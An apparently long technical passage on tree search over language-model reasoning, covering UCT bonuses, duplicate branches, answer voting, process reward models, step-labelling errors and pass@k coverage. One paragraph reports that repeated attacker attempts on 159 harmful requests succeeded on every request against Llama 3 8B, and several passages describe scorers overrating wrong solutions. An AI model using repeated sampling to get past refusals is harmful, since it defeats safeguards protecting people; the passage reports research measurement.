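Actual searches do far better than this. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees with B moves at each point and D moves in a game, and found that it needed on the order of B^(D/2) rounds to settle on the correct move. With four candidates and eight steps, that would be roughly 256 rounds, twice the upper end of the usual range for mathematics. Those trees also had a complete list of moves and an exact result for every finished game.

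The proof has also drawn criticism. The logarithm in the bonus comes from work on slot machines whose odds never change, but a branch's average drifts as the search below it improves. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024) describes how Shah and colleagues identified this limitation and replaced the logarithm with a polynomial expression. UCT with the logarithm is still the usual choice in practice.

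A short search over sampled text doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. It ends long before the limit the theorem describes, and its K actions are only the few steps the model proposed. With progressive widening, the number of children keeps growing, so K isn't fixed.

Text also makes repeated states less common. Two lines of algebra that differ by one word are separate nodes, each with its own statistics, whereas in Go different orders of play can lead to the same board. Kocsis and Szepesvári note, about search in general, that a selective search gains its advantage by returning to the same states and using the results recorded there. If it seldom does, it performs no better than plain random sampling.

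### When to stop

With an exact verifier, a search can stop at the first solution that passes instead of using its whole budget. The mathematics tests in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* stop at 16 finished solutions or 128 rounds, whichever comes first. The limit on rounds matters because a round may extend the tree without finishing a solution.

A program that chooses the most-visited branch can sometimes stop early without changing the first step of the answer. Suppose the root's leading child has 60 visits, the next has 25, and 30 rounds remain. Even if all 30 went to the second child, it would end with 55 visits, fewer than the leader already has.

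Abandoning weak branches also reduces computation. *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked nodes in which the model had little confidence. On average, 91.3% ended with a lower reward score than the best solution, and only 6.2% were the first to reach the best score. This is a reasonable case for pruning, but "best" here means best according to the reward model. If the reward model and the language model make the same mistakes, pruning removes branches that might have revealed them.

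The search can also waste rounds on finished solutions. In the loop above, the program may select a node that already holds a complete answer, score it again and add another visit. If the scorer always gives the same grade, the round yields no new information. The version of UCT that Kim and colleagues use skips any part of the tree that it has fully explored. Logging how many rounds produce new text will show whether repeated scoring is a problem.

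### Choosing the final answer

In a game, the program plays one move and searches again after the opponent's reply. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes the standard rule for choosing that move, which is to pick the one with the most visits. *MCTS-Reasoning* applies the same rule at each level of the tree, following the most-visited child until it reaches an answer. Kocsis and Szepesvári's original procedure instead picks the action with the highest average reward.

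After the update in the worked example, the first and third children both have a value of 0.5, but the first has six visits and the third only two. Choosing by visit count favours the first child, which has more evidence behind it. It also helps avoid choosing a child whose value of 1 comes from a single lucky rollout. If two children have the same number of visits, their values can break the tie, as in the code from *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

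In a search over text, the most-visited path may stop at a half-finished solution. *MCTS-Reasoning* then returns no answer, even if there are good ones elsewhere in the tree. So it makes sense to collect all the finished solutions and choose among them. With a reliable test suite, the program can return the highest-scoring solution regardless of its visit count.

Without such a test, the search can choose an answer by majority vote, counting each finished solution once, or by weighted vote, counting each in proportion to its value. Weighting helps only if the scorer is right more often than the majority vote. Suppose a search on the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8 finished three solutions, two giving x = 7 with a value of 0.4 each and one giving x = 5 with a value of 0.9. The majority vote gives 7, which is correct, but the weighted vote gives 5, by 0.9 to 0.8.

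Votes from one tree are also less reliable than the same number of votes from independent attempts. Every solution beneath the faulty line 3x − 2 = x + 8 repeats its mistake, and the selection rule determines how many solutions that branch contributes. If an early rollout there scored high by chance, the wrong answer may win most of the votes. A simple precaution is to check how many different children of the root the winning votes come from.

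### Branches that repeat the same idea

Children sampled from a language model often express the same idea, but the search counts visits to each one as if they were different. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) observe in *SYMPHONY* that repeated samples from one model tend to follow the same dominant line of reasoning. They therefore use several models and apply a formula much like UCT to choose which one writes the next step.

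*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) measured the effect of this repetition in a beam search with 20 children per node, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B on school-level word problems. Steps with more similar continuations tended to produce fewer distinct answers, with an average correlation of about −0.5. Extra computation on highly repetitive steps barely improved accuracy.

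In MCTS, the exploration bonus makes the problem worse. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, by Xuan Zhang and colleagues, gives an example from a real search. Branch A, which solved a problem by substitution, had eight visits. Branch B, which used the same substitution in other words, and branch C, which took a different approach, had one visit each. Assuming the parent had ten visits and c = 1, UCT gives A a bonus of 0.54 and gives both B and C a bonus of 1.52. The bonus therefore favors the reworded idea as much as the new one. If A and B shared a visit count, it would be nine, and B's bonus would fall to 0.51.

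The paper proves what separate counters cost in the long run. Its measure is regret, the total reward that a search loses by not choosing the best option every time. In the simplest version there is one choice to make repeatedly, and the options fall into groups whose members have identical odds. With separate counters, the regret after T rounds grows like

2 · ln T · Σ m_c / Δ_c

where the sum runs over the inferior groups, m_c is the number of options in group c, and Δ_c is the gap between its average reward and the best. With shared counters, each m_c becomes 1. So if every inferior idea appears in m wordings, separate counters lead to m times the regret. The same factor holds for a whole tree, where the costs add up along the best path.

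This result, like the guarantee for UCT, describes very long searches. The same analysis implies that the program tries each inferior option about 2 · ln T / Δ² times. For a gap of 0.2 and 128 rounds, that is about 243 tries, more than the total number of rounds. The theorem also assumes that the best option has no duplicates and that the shared-counter program knows which options belong together. A short search loses rounds to duplicates for a simpler reason, which is that UCT tries each new wording once before it compares the children.

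In practice the program has no list of duplicates, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the counts from the model's hidden representations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, LPC-MCTS (for "learned pseudo-count"), trains a small add-on to the model to predict random coin flips. Each time the search meets a representation, the program pairs it with a fresh list of flips, written as +1 or −1. Because the flips are random, the add-on can do no better than output the average of those it has seen for that representation. After one occurrence, the square of that average is 1. After n occurrences, the flips partly cancel, and the square is 1/n on average. The program averages the squares over 20 coins to reduce noise, then takes the inverse as the estimated count.

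The add-on gives similar outputs for similar representations, so a visit to one wording should also raise the count of a similar one. To get a count for a whole node, the program averages over the least familiar 30% of the node's tokens, leaving out isolated ones where it can. In the UCT bonus, this count replaces n, and its sum over all the siblings replaces N. The values Q still come from each branch's own visits, so two branches that look alike can have different values.

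Zhang and colleagues tested this on five sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, HMMT February 2025 and BRUMO 2025), with models that could run code. To isolate the effect on the search, they took models that had already been through their own training and changed only the counts used at inference. This table gives the average percentage of correct solutions over the five sets:

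| Model | Ordinary visit counts | Learned counts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.00 | 32.79 | 3.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.79 | 66.50 | 2.71 |

Accuracy rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, where it fell from 74.4% to 72.9%. On seven question-answering benchmarks that required looking up documents, the gains were much smaller, 0.58 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.45 for Llama-3.2-3B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those searches had fewer distinct branches for the counts to tell apart, about 1.8 at the first level against 4.1 in mathematics. (Using the counts in training too produced larger gains.)

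The team ran these tests itself, on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The percentages are averages over the 16 solutions from each search, so they don't measure how often a single chosen answer was right. The models were also trained together with the learned counts, so a model without that training might gain less.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising duplicates. The counts follow meaning only loosely, and their correlation with standard measures of textual similarity was between 0.25 and 0.36. After 16 training updates on one branch, the estimated count of a sibling with the same line of reasoning rose by just 5.5%, while that of a sibling with a different line fell by 3.2%. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues froze the add-on during the tests, so a branch's learned count stayed the same however often the search returned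 to it. The bonus therefore favoured reasoning that was rare in training, which may be useful but is different from keeping track of the current search.

On AIME 2024 and 2025, the searches with learned counts generated 22% fewer tokens with Qwen3-4B and 42% fewer with Qwen2.5-7B, but the time per solution rose or fell by less than 7%. The main practical obstacle is that the program needs the model's hidden representations, which commercial APIs generally don't provide.

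Merging duplicates works with any model. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) groups candidate steps that mean the same thing, such as two ways of asking how many pages Julie read yesterday, and applies a version of PUCT to the groups. *Chopping Trees* (2025) merges similar nodes before adding them to the tree. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) uses a separate model to turn each new node into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters nodes whose numbers are close. Each cluster takes one place in the tree, but the program keeps the text of every member and expands the highest-scoring one first.

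Merging can go wrong when steps with similar wording differ greatly in substance. A model that compares texts would rate "add 6 to both sides" and "subtract 6 from both sides" as very similar, but only the first helps to solve 3x − 6 = x + 8. Comparing the resulting equations or program outputs is safer when the steps have an exact form.

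## Scoring partial and finished solutions

Selection and backup only work with the scores that reach them, so a search with a poor scorer will spend its budget on the wrong branches however well the rest of the program works. Scorers differ in what they measure, what they cost and how they go wrong:

| Scorer | What it measures | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every inference in a formal proof is valid | Little computation, but the problem must be in a formal language | Passes a proof of the wrong theorem |
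| Program tests | Output on chosen inputs | One run of the program per test | Pass a program that fails on other inputs |
| Simulator | The result of a plan in a model of the real system | From milliseconds to hours | Wrong wherever the model departs from reality |
| Outcome reward model | The chance that a finished answer is right | One model call per solution | Overrates convincing wrong solutions |
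| Process reward model | The quality of each step | One model call per node | Unreliable early in a solution and on unfamiliar problems |
| Agreement among answers | How often separate attempts end in the same answer | Several finished solutions | Rewards mistakes that the attempts share |
| The model grading itself | The model's own judgement of its work | One more model call | Misses errors the model tends to make |

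A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof. But somebody has to translate the problem into the checker's language, and a mistake in the translation can turn the theorem into an easier one. On a half-finished proof, the checker can confirm the lines so far and list the goals that remain, but it can't determine whether those goals can be proved.

Program tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. A function that should sort a list might pass ten tests and still lose repeated entries. A test can also reject a correct program, for example by requiring one output order when the task allows several. Simulators have similar gaps. A search may settle on a plan that works only because of a gap in the simulator, and its users may then have to fix the simulator and search again.

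A search program can score answers without a separate grader by measuring how often the model's continuations agree. If six of eight continuations from a node end in x = 7, the program can give that answer a score of 0.75. rStar, a system that Wei and colleagues describe, uses majority votes as the reward in its search. Scoring by agreement requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers better than essays. It fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

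To have a model grade its own solution, a search program can ask it whether the solution is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested this on pairs of one correct and one wrong program, counting how often the correct one scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. CodeLlama-13B, grading programs it had written itself, got 58% and 49% on two sets of database queries and 62% on school-level word problems. In half of a sample of 50 misjudged pairs, it gave the higher score to a query that wouldn't run. Giving zero to every program that failed to run, and showing the model the output of the others, raised the database figures to 84% and 80%. Current models are much better judges than CodeLlama, but it still makes sense to run any exact check that takes little compute before asking a model to grade.

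### What a reward model predicts

A reward model is usually a language model trained further as a grader. An outcome reward model learns from finished solutions with known answers. A process reward model takes the problem and the steps so far and grades the latest step, so it can score a node without a rollout.

To grade a whole solution, the program has to combine the scores of its steps. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.2, the average is 0.88, the minimum 0.2 and the product 0.13. The average nearly hides the bad step, while the product also penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 multiply to only 0.60. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several rules for choosing among eight solutions. The last step's score, the minimum, the average and the product gave accuracies between 72.0% and 72.7%,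 with no significant difference between them. The maximum and the sum were clearly worse, at 68.8% and 67.6%. A sum gives longer solutions higher scores, and a maximum ignores every step but the best.

A step can also be correct but useless, like the opening 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24, which led to a dead end. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which judge whether a step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will end in the right answer. A search mostly needs the prediction to choose a branch. Many "process reward models" are closer to value models because of how their developers label the training data.

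### Labelling steps with rollouts

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, and people who can mark advanced mathematics line by line are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, got the labels from rollouts instead. They took a problem with a known answer and a solution written by a model, cut the solution off after a given step, and had a model, the "completer", finish it several times from there. They then compared the final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of completions that are correct:

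soft label = correct completions / all completions

The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions. A reward model trained on such labels can grade steps in new problems whose answers are unknown.

Suppose a solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 8 begins with the faulty line 3x − 2 = x + 8. Of eight completions, five continue from the error and reach x = 5. The other three correct the line and reach the right answer, x = 7. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1, although the step is wrong.

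Now suppose a weaker model completes the correct line 3x − 6 = x + 8 and makes a sign error in five of eight attempts. That line also gets 0.375 and 1, so the labels don't distinguish a correct step from a wrong one. (Eight completions are a small sample, too. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%.)

A value estimate of 0.375 is reasonable in both cases, because a search with the same completer would succeed from either node about three times in eight. The label is misleading if people treat it as a judgement of the step itself, or if a different model completes the solutions during the search.

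Labelling every step takes a lot of computation. A 16-step solution with eight completions per step needs 128 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. It starts with a solution whose answer is wrong and runs eight completions from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, OmegaPRM assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second; otherwise it searches the first. It keeps halving the suspect part until one step is left. For the 16-step solution, this takes four rounds, or 32 rollouts.

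OmegaPRM also keeps all its rollouts in a tree, so it can start new halving searches from old ones. It prioritises wrong answers that branch off from nodes with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. With the same computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, against 200,000 from labelling every step, though this comparison doesn't measure the labels' accuracy. The halving also depends on the assumption behind the hard label. If the error is in step 3 and one completion from step 8 happens to repair it, the method will wrongly search for the error after step 8.

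### How often these labels are wrong

More completions make a hard label of 1 more likely, even for a wrong step. If the completer repairs a wrong step 10% of the time, that step has a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1 after four completions, 57% after eight and 97% after 32. This fits the results Wang and colleagues got when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four completions and less often with more, while soft labels kept improving. The completer in that test had trained on the same questions or variations of them. When the team removed those questions from the training data, the labels became markedly worse, so 86% is probably too high for new problems.

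*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined the labelling errors on a larger scale. The team ran eight completions from each step with four models, using *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the earliest mistake. Labels that placed the mistake too early came mostly from questions the completer could rarely answer, where it failed even from correct steps. Labels that placed it too late were common where a strong completer repaired the mistake. For the stronger Qwen model, these late labels were concentrated in questions it usually answered correctly.

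Ding and colleagues divide a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves the question half the time, a label of 0.375 becomes 0.75. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the same label becomes 0.42, because the step has made success much less likely. This adjusts for a weak completer but can't identify a wrong step that the completer later repaired.

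Alibaba's team compared step labels from rollouts, a large language model judge and human annotators. They trained a reward model on each kind of label, then tested each model on choosing the best of eight solutions and finding the first error in the ProcessBench solutions.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
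| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels worked best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them, but slightly worse than the others for choosing an answer. None of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer reached through faulty steps, so a lenient reward model can do well at it. A good best-of-n result is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge individual steps.

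Zhang and colleagues got better labels by keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

The evidence on soft and hard labels is mixed. Luo and colleagues classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. Wang and colleagues saw little difference, and the Alibaba team found hard labels much better, but only after filtering. One likely reason is that a hard label marks a wrong step as fully correct if even one completion happens to repair it, which matters less once filtering has removed most such steps.

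### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen and colleagues asked how good a scorer must be for tree search to outperform best-of-n, which they call re-ranking and ran with five samples. They used CodeLlama-13B to write database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from Bird, a harder one, and to write short Python programs to solve 500 school-level word problems.

The researchers controlled the scorer's accuracy by starting with a perfect scorer, which compared each program's output with the correct output, and inverting some of its scores at random. At a setting of 0.8, for example, the scorer returned the true score s 80% of the time and 1 − s otherwise. Up to 0.8, tree search did worse than both re-ranking and a method that repeatedly revised one solution. At 0.9, its results improved sharply and it began to overtake the other two. With a perfect scorer, it answered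 76.2% of the Spider questions, against 71.0% for re-ranking. The gains on Bird and the word problems were not statistically significant.

With real models as scorers, tree search never had a significant advantage. The best scorer on Spider, a version of CodeLlama with extra training and access to program outputs, ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly. With this scorer, re-ranking answered 70.3% of the questions correctly and tree search 67.5%. Tree search was also much slower. It took 263 to 405 seconds per question on Bird, depending on the scorer, while re-ranking took 16 to 24. Rollouts took up most of the extra time.

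The 90% accuracy requirement depends on how this search worked, though people sometimes quote it as a general rule. Chen and colleagues call the search a kind of MCTS, but it always extended the highest-scoring partial program and had no bonus for rarely visited nodes. It also gave each step the maximum score of its rollouts. If a hopeless step has five completions, all wrong, a scorer that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of wrongly giving at least one of them a score of 1. At 80% accuracy, the chance is 67%. Taking the maximum preserves that error, so a search that averaged the scores might tolerate a less accurate scorer.

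However, the simulated errors were independent, whereas a real scorer tends to repeat its mistakes. If it overrates one solution with a forgotten minus sign, it will probably overrate the next one too, and more rollouts won't help. The results also come from 2023 models, so they are better evidence that the scorer matters than of where the threshold lies today.

### Process reward models inside a search

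A more recent test reached a similar conclusion with a specialised scorer. Cinquin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics, with the process reward model that its developers had trained for it. They averaged the results over 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4 |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7 |
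| Beam search (better of two versions) | 71.9 |
| MCTS | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS were not significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems, but the reward model failed to pick a correct one for about 7% of the problems.

The reward model was less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end. It also did worse on problems unlike those in its training data. These weaknesses help explain why best-first search did so badly, since it follows the scores of unfinished solutions and stops at the first finished one. The tested version of MCTS completed every solution by rollout and used the reward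 model's scores only for finished solutions.

That version avoids the reward model's weakest judgements but spends computation on rollouts. Other systems replace rollouts with the reward model. *PROPA* (2025), which handles questions about images, does so because full rollouts would take too much computation when answering. It trains its reward model on search trees that the answering model produced earlier, so the training data at least resembles what the reward model has to score. *PRO-Step* (2026), which handles questions answered from retrieved documents, does so because rollouts give credit to a flawed step if the final answer is still right, whereas *PRO-Step* is meant to score such steps low.

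Replacing rollouts with a reward model is reasonable if the reward model can distinguish good early steps from bad ones. One can check this by running about 30 rollouts from each of several early nodes, on problems with known answers, and comparing the success rates with the reward model's scores. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one language model with one reward model, so another pair might do better.

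Wei and colleagues advise spending about 20% to 30% of the computation on evaluation. This is their own summary of the literature, and they don't cite an experiment that varied the share. The figure also depends on what counts as evaluation. Suppose a program adds the third step of an eight-step solution, generates the other five steps as a rollout and calls the scorer once. If the rollout counts as evaluation, six of the seven calls go to evaluation, or 86%. If it counts as generating new nodes, the share is 14%. It is more useful to compare the final answers from a scorer that needs little computation and one that needs more, with the same total computation for each search.

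### Testing a scorer before the search

A day of testing the scorer can prevent a large search from running on bad scores. The test problems need to resemble the real ones and have known answers.

1. Run a small search on these problems and save every node with its score.
2. Draw about 200 nodes at random and label each one right or wrong without looking at its score.
3. Choose a pass mark. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong nodes that score above it, and the false-failure rate is the share of right nodes that score below it.
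4. Draw another 100 nodes from the top 5% of scores, label them in the same way and count how many are wrong.

ProcessBench offers a workable definition of a wrong step in a partial solution, which covers faulty calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions. Its annotators marked only the earliest error, because the correctness of steps that build on an error is debatable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the pass mark at 0.5 and treats the first step that scores below it as the error. A different mark may suit another scorer, but it should be the same for both samples. If the scorer is meant to predict success rather than correctness, the labels should come from rollouts by the model that will run the search.

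The two error rates need to be measured separately because a single figure can hide the fact that a scorer is useless. In the Alibaba comparison, one reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels accepted 95% of the correct solutions to a set of olympiad-level problems but found the first error in only 4% of the faulty ones. The plain average is about 50%. ProcessBench instead uses the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only when both figures are high. Here it is 7.7%.

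A false failure discards a good solution, but the search may find another, whereas a false pass can end the search with a wrong answer or lead to many more visits to a bad branch.

High-scoring nodes need their own sample because selection concentrates false passes among them. Suppose a search produces 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are right, and the scorer passes 10% of the wrong solutions and fails 10% of the right ones. It will pass 90 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, so half of those that pass are wrong even though the scorer is 90% accurate. On a harder problem, with only 10 right solutions in 1,000, it will pass 9 right ones and 99 wrong ones. Keeping only the highest scores can increase the share of wrong solutions further, and under heavy selection the true quality of the selected solutions may even fall.

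A sample of 100 is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If 10 of the 100 top nodes are wrong, the true share could be from about 6% to 17%. It also helps to count how often the right node scores higher in pairs of siblings where one is right and one is wrong, because selection compares siblings.

The wrong nodes that score highest often share a feature that raises their score. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, CodeLlama was supposed to correct its own Python programs but often added explanations in plain English. The explanations raised the score because they repeated words from the problem, but they also stopped the programs from running. The final answers were right 10% of the time, compared with 39% when the model wrote a single program. Adding a check that the program runs raised accuracy from 10% to 42%.

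The test is worth repeating whenever the model that writes the solutions changes. On competition problems, Wang and colleagues' reward model chose correct answers from one model's solutions more often than a majority vote did (37.3% to 35.1%). After further training improved the model writing the solutions, the same kind of reward model did worse than the vote (41.1% to 42.3%). The search method can also matter, so *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) tests its reward model with best-of-n, beam search and MCTS, and with four different models writing the solutions.

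## Estimating how many runs are needed to find a solution

Even a perfect scorer can't pick out a correct solution that the search never produced. The chance of producing one depends on how often a single run succeeds and how many runs there are. A run is one complete attempt from scratch, which can be a single chain of thought or a whole tree search.

### The chance of at least one success

If a run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

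P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, the chance that 100 runs all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3%, which leaves an 86.7% chance of at least one success. Solving the formula for k gives the number of runs for a chosen target:

k = ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If each run independently has a 2% chance of finding a solution (p = 0.02), a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 149 runs. For small p, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is approximately 3/p, which gives 150 here. The first success takes 1/p runs on average, or 50, but 50 runs will all fail 36% of the time.

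The formula assumes that the runs are independent and have the same p. Its estimates are far too optimistic for runs at a temperature near zero, because those runs are nearly identical.

### Why an average success rate misleads

Nobody knows p for a new problem, and using the average success rate on a benchmark can overestimate how many problems repeated runs will solve, because p varies between problems. Suppose the average is 0.02, but half the problems have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0. After 100 runs per problem, the search has solved 98.3% of the first half and none of the second. Coverage is 49.2% instead of the 86.7% calculated from the average, and no number of runs will bring it above 50%.

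The gap arises because a second success on the same problem adds nothing to coverage. Doubling p from 0.02 to 0.04 raises a problem's chance of success in 100 runs by less than 12 points, while reducing p to zero lowers it by 86.7 points. Whenever problems differ in difficulty, coverage over several runs will be lower than the value calculated from the average success rate.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice and solved six each time. If every problem had had the same 12.5% chance of being solved in each run, the two runs together should have solved about eleven different problems. They solved eight, because four problems were solved in both runs.

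Failed runs also help estimate p. In the half-and-half example, a problem still unsolved after 100 runs is almost certainly one of the impossible ones, since only 1.7% of such problems have p = 0.04. The chance that the next run succeeds has fallen from 2% to 0.07%. Someone who still uses the average of 2% will continue long after more runs have stopped being worthwhile.

### Measuring coverage with pass@k

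The direct way to measure coverage after k runs is to make n runs on each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. The estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With ten runs, two successes and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three runs and 56 ways to choose three failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 53.3%. Averaging over all the problems gives the coverage of the benchmark.

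Putting the observed rate c/n into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. This method's estimates are too low on average because it treats the three runs as draws with replacement, as if the same failed run could come up twice. The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

The estimate can still be noisy. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that its variance depends on k. When k equals n, each problem contributes 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise. For 50 problems with p = 0.02 and n = k = 100, the standard error of the average is about 5 percentage points. Making more than k runs per problem reduces this error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimate's full distribution for agent runs, for readers who need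 exact error bars.

### Large Language Monkeys

The best-known measurements of coverage come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The team drew 10,000 independent solutions per problem from two Llama 3 models on four tasks: school-level word problems, competition mathematics, formal proofs in Lean and competitive programming. The fifth task was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in a real code repository. For this task, the team used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and made 250 attempts per issue, each a full session of reading and editing files.

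On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts per issue would have solved about 99%. Some other gains were larger in relative terms, such as that of Gemma-2B, a very small model, which went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems after 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts each, so repeated attempts don't help a model that essentially never writes a correct program.

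These results come from 2024 models, so the absolute figures are out of date, but the gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it is still instructive. On the competition mathematics problems, coverage with Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried selecting one answer without knowing the correct one, using a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, or a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

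Majority voting plateaus because the most common answer is usually settled after 100 samples, and a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples won't change it. A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but extra samples also add wrong solutions that it may overrate.

An exact verifier removes this problem, but test suites are often inexact. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave different results on the same code, although excluding these issues made little difference to the overall results. If a wrong patch passes such a test 1% of the time, the formula for at least one success gives a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong patches will pass. The tests for the programming problems erred in the other direction, rejecting supposedly correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions.

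A problem with no successes may also have a faulty answer key. Within 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the recorded answer to all but one of the school-level word problems, and that one recorded answer was wrong.

### Why coverage can follow a power law

Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often fits coverage over several orders of magnitude:

−ln(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b)

with positive constants a and b that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. So the curve describes a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the unsolved share by about the same factor. The fit isn't universal, and it was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs.

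This seems to conflict with what happens on a single problem. There, each new attempt multiplies the chance of having no success by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains how both can be true.

Suppose a benchmark contains problems of every difficulty in equal measure, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

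∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. For comparison, a single problem with a 10% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts would have a chance of one in 100 billion after 99.

The average falls slowly because the model tends to solve the easy problems first. After k attempts, it has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k, and most of those that remain are harder. Further progress depends on how many problems have very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The even spread corresponds to b = 1. With b = 0.5, very hard problems are more common, and ten times as many attempts divide the unsolved share by only about 3.2.

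The same team checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers repeatedly tried to make a model answer. In both cases, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially. The average followed a power law except for Llama 3 8B, where the attacks succeeded on every request within the budget. Because none of the requests was nearly impossible for that model, the success rate rose faster than any power law would.

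The exponent therefore depends on the collection of problems as much as on the model. A curve fitted to one benchmark is little help in predicting results on a single new problem, or on another benchmark with a different mix of difficulties.

### Predicting coverage from a small sample

Ten thousand attempts per problem cost a lot, so several researchers have tried to predict coverage from fewer. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, described the spread of difficulties by a Beta distribution, the same family of curves that one version of AB-MCTS uses for its scores. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

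(β / (α + β)) · ((β + 1) / (α + β + 1)) · … · ((β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1))

Each factor is the failure rate of the next attempt among the problems that have resisted all the earlier ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the average success rate is 10%:

| Attempts per problem | Coverage if every p is 0.1 | Coverage with the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 45.3% |
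| 100 | 99.997% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 93.5% |

After k failures in a row, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + k). Here it falls from 10% to 0.5% after 100 failures. A workable rule is to stop when that chance, multiplied by the value of a solution, is less than the cost of another attempt.

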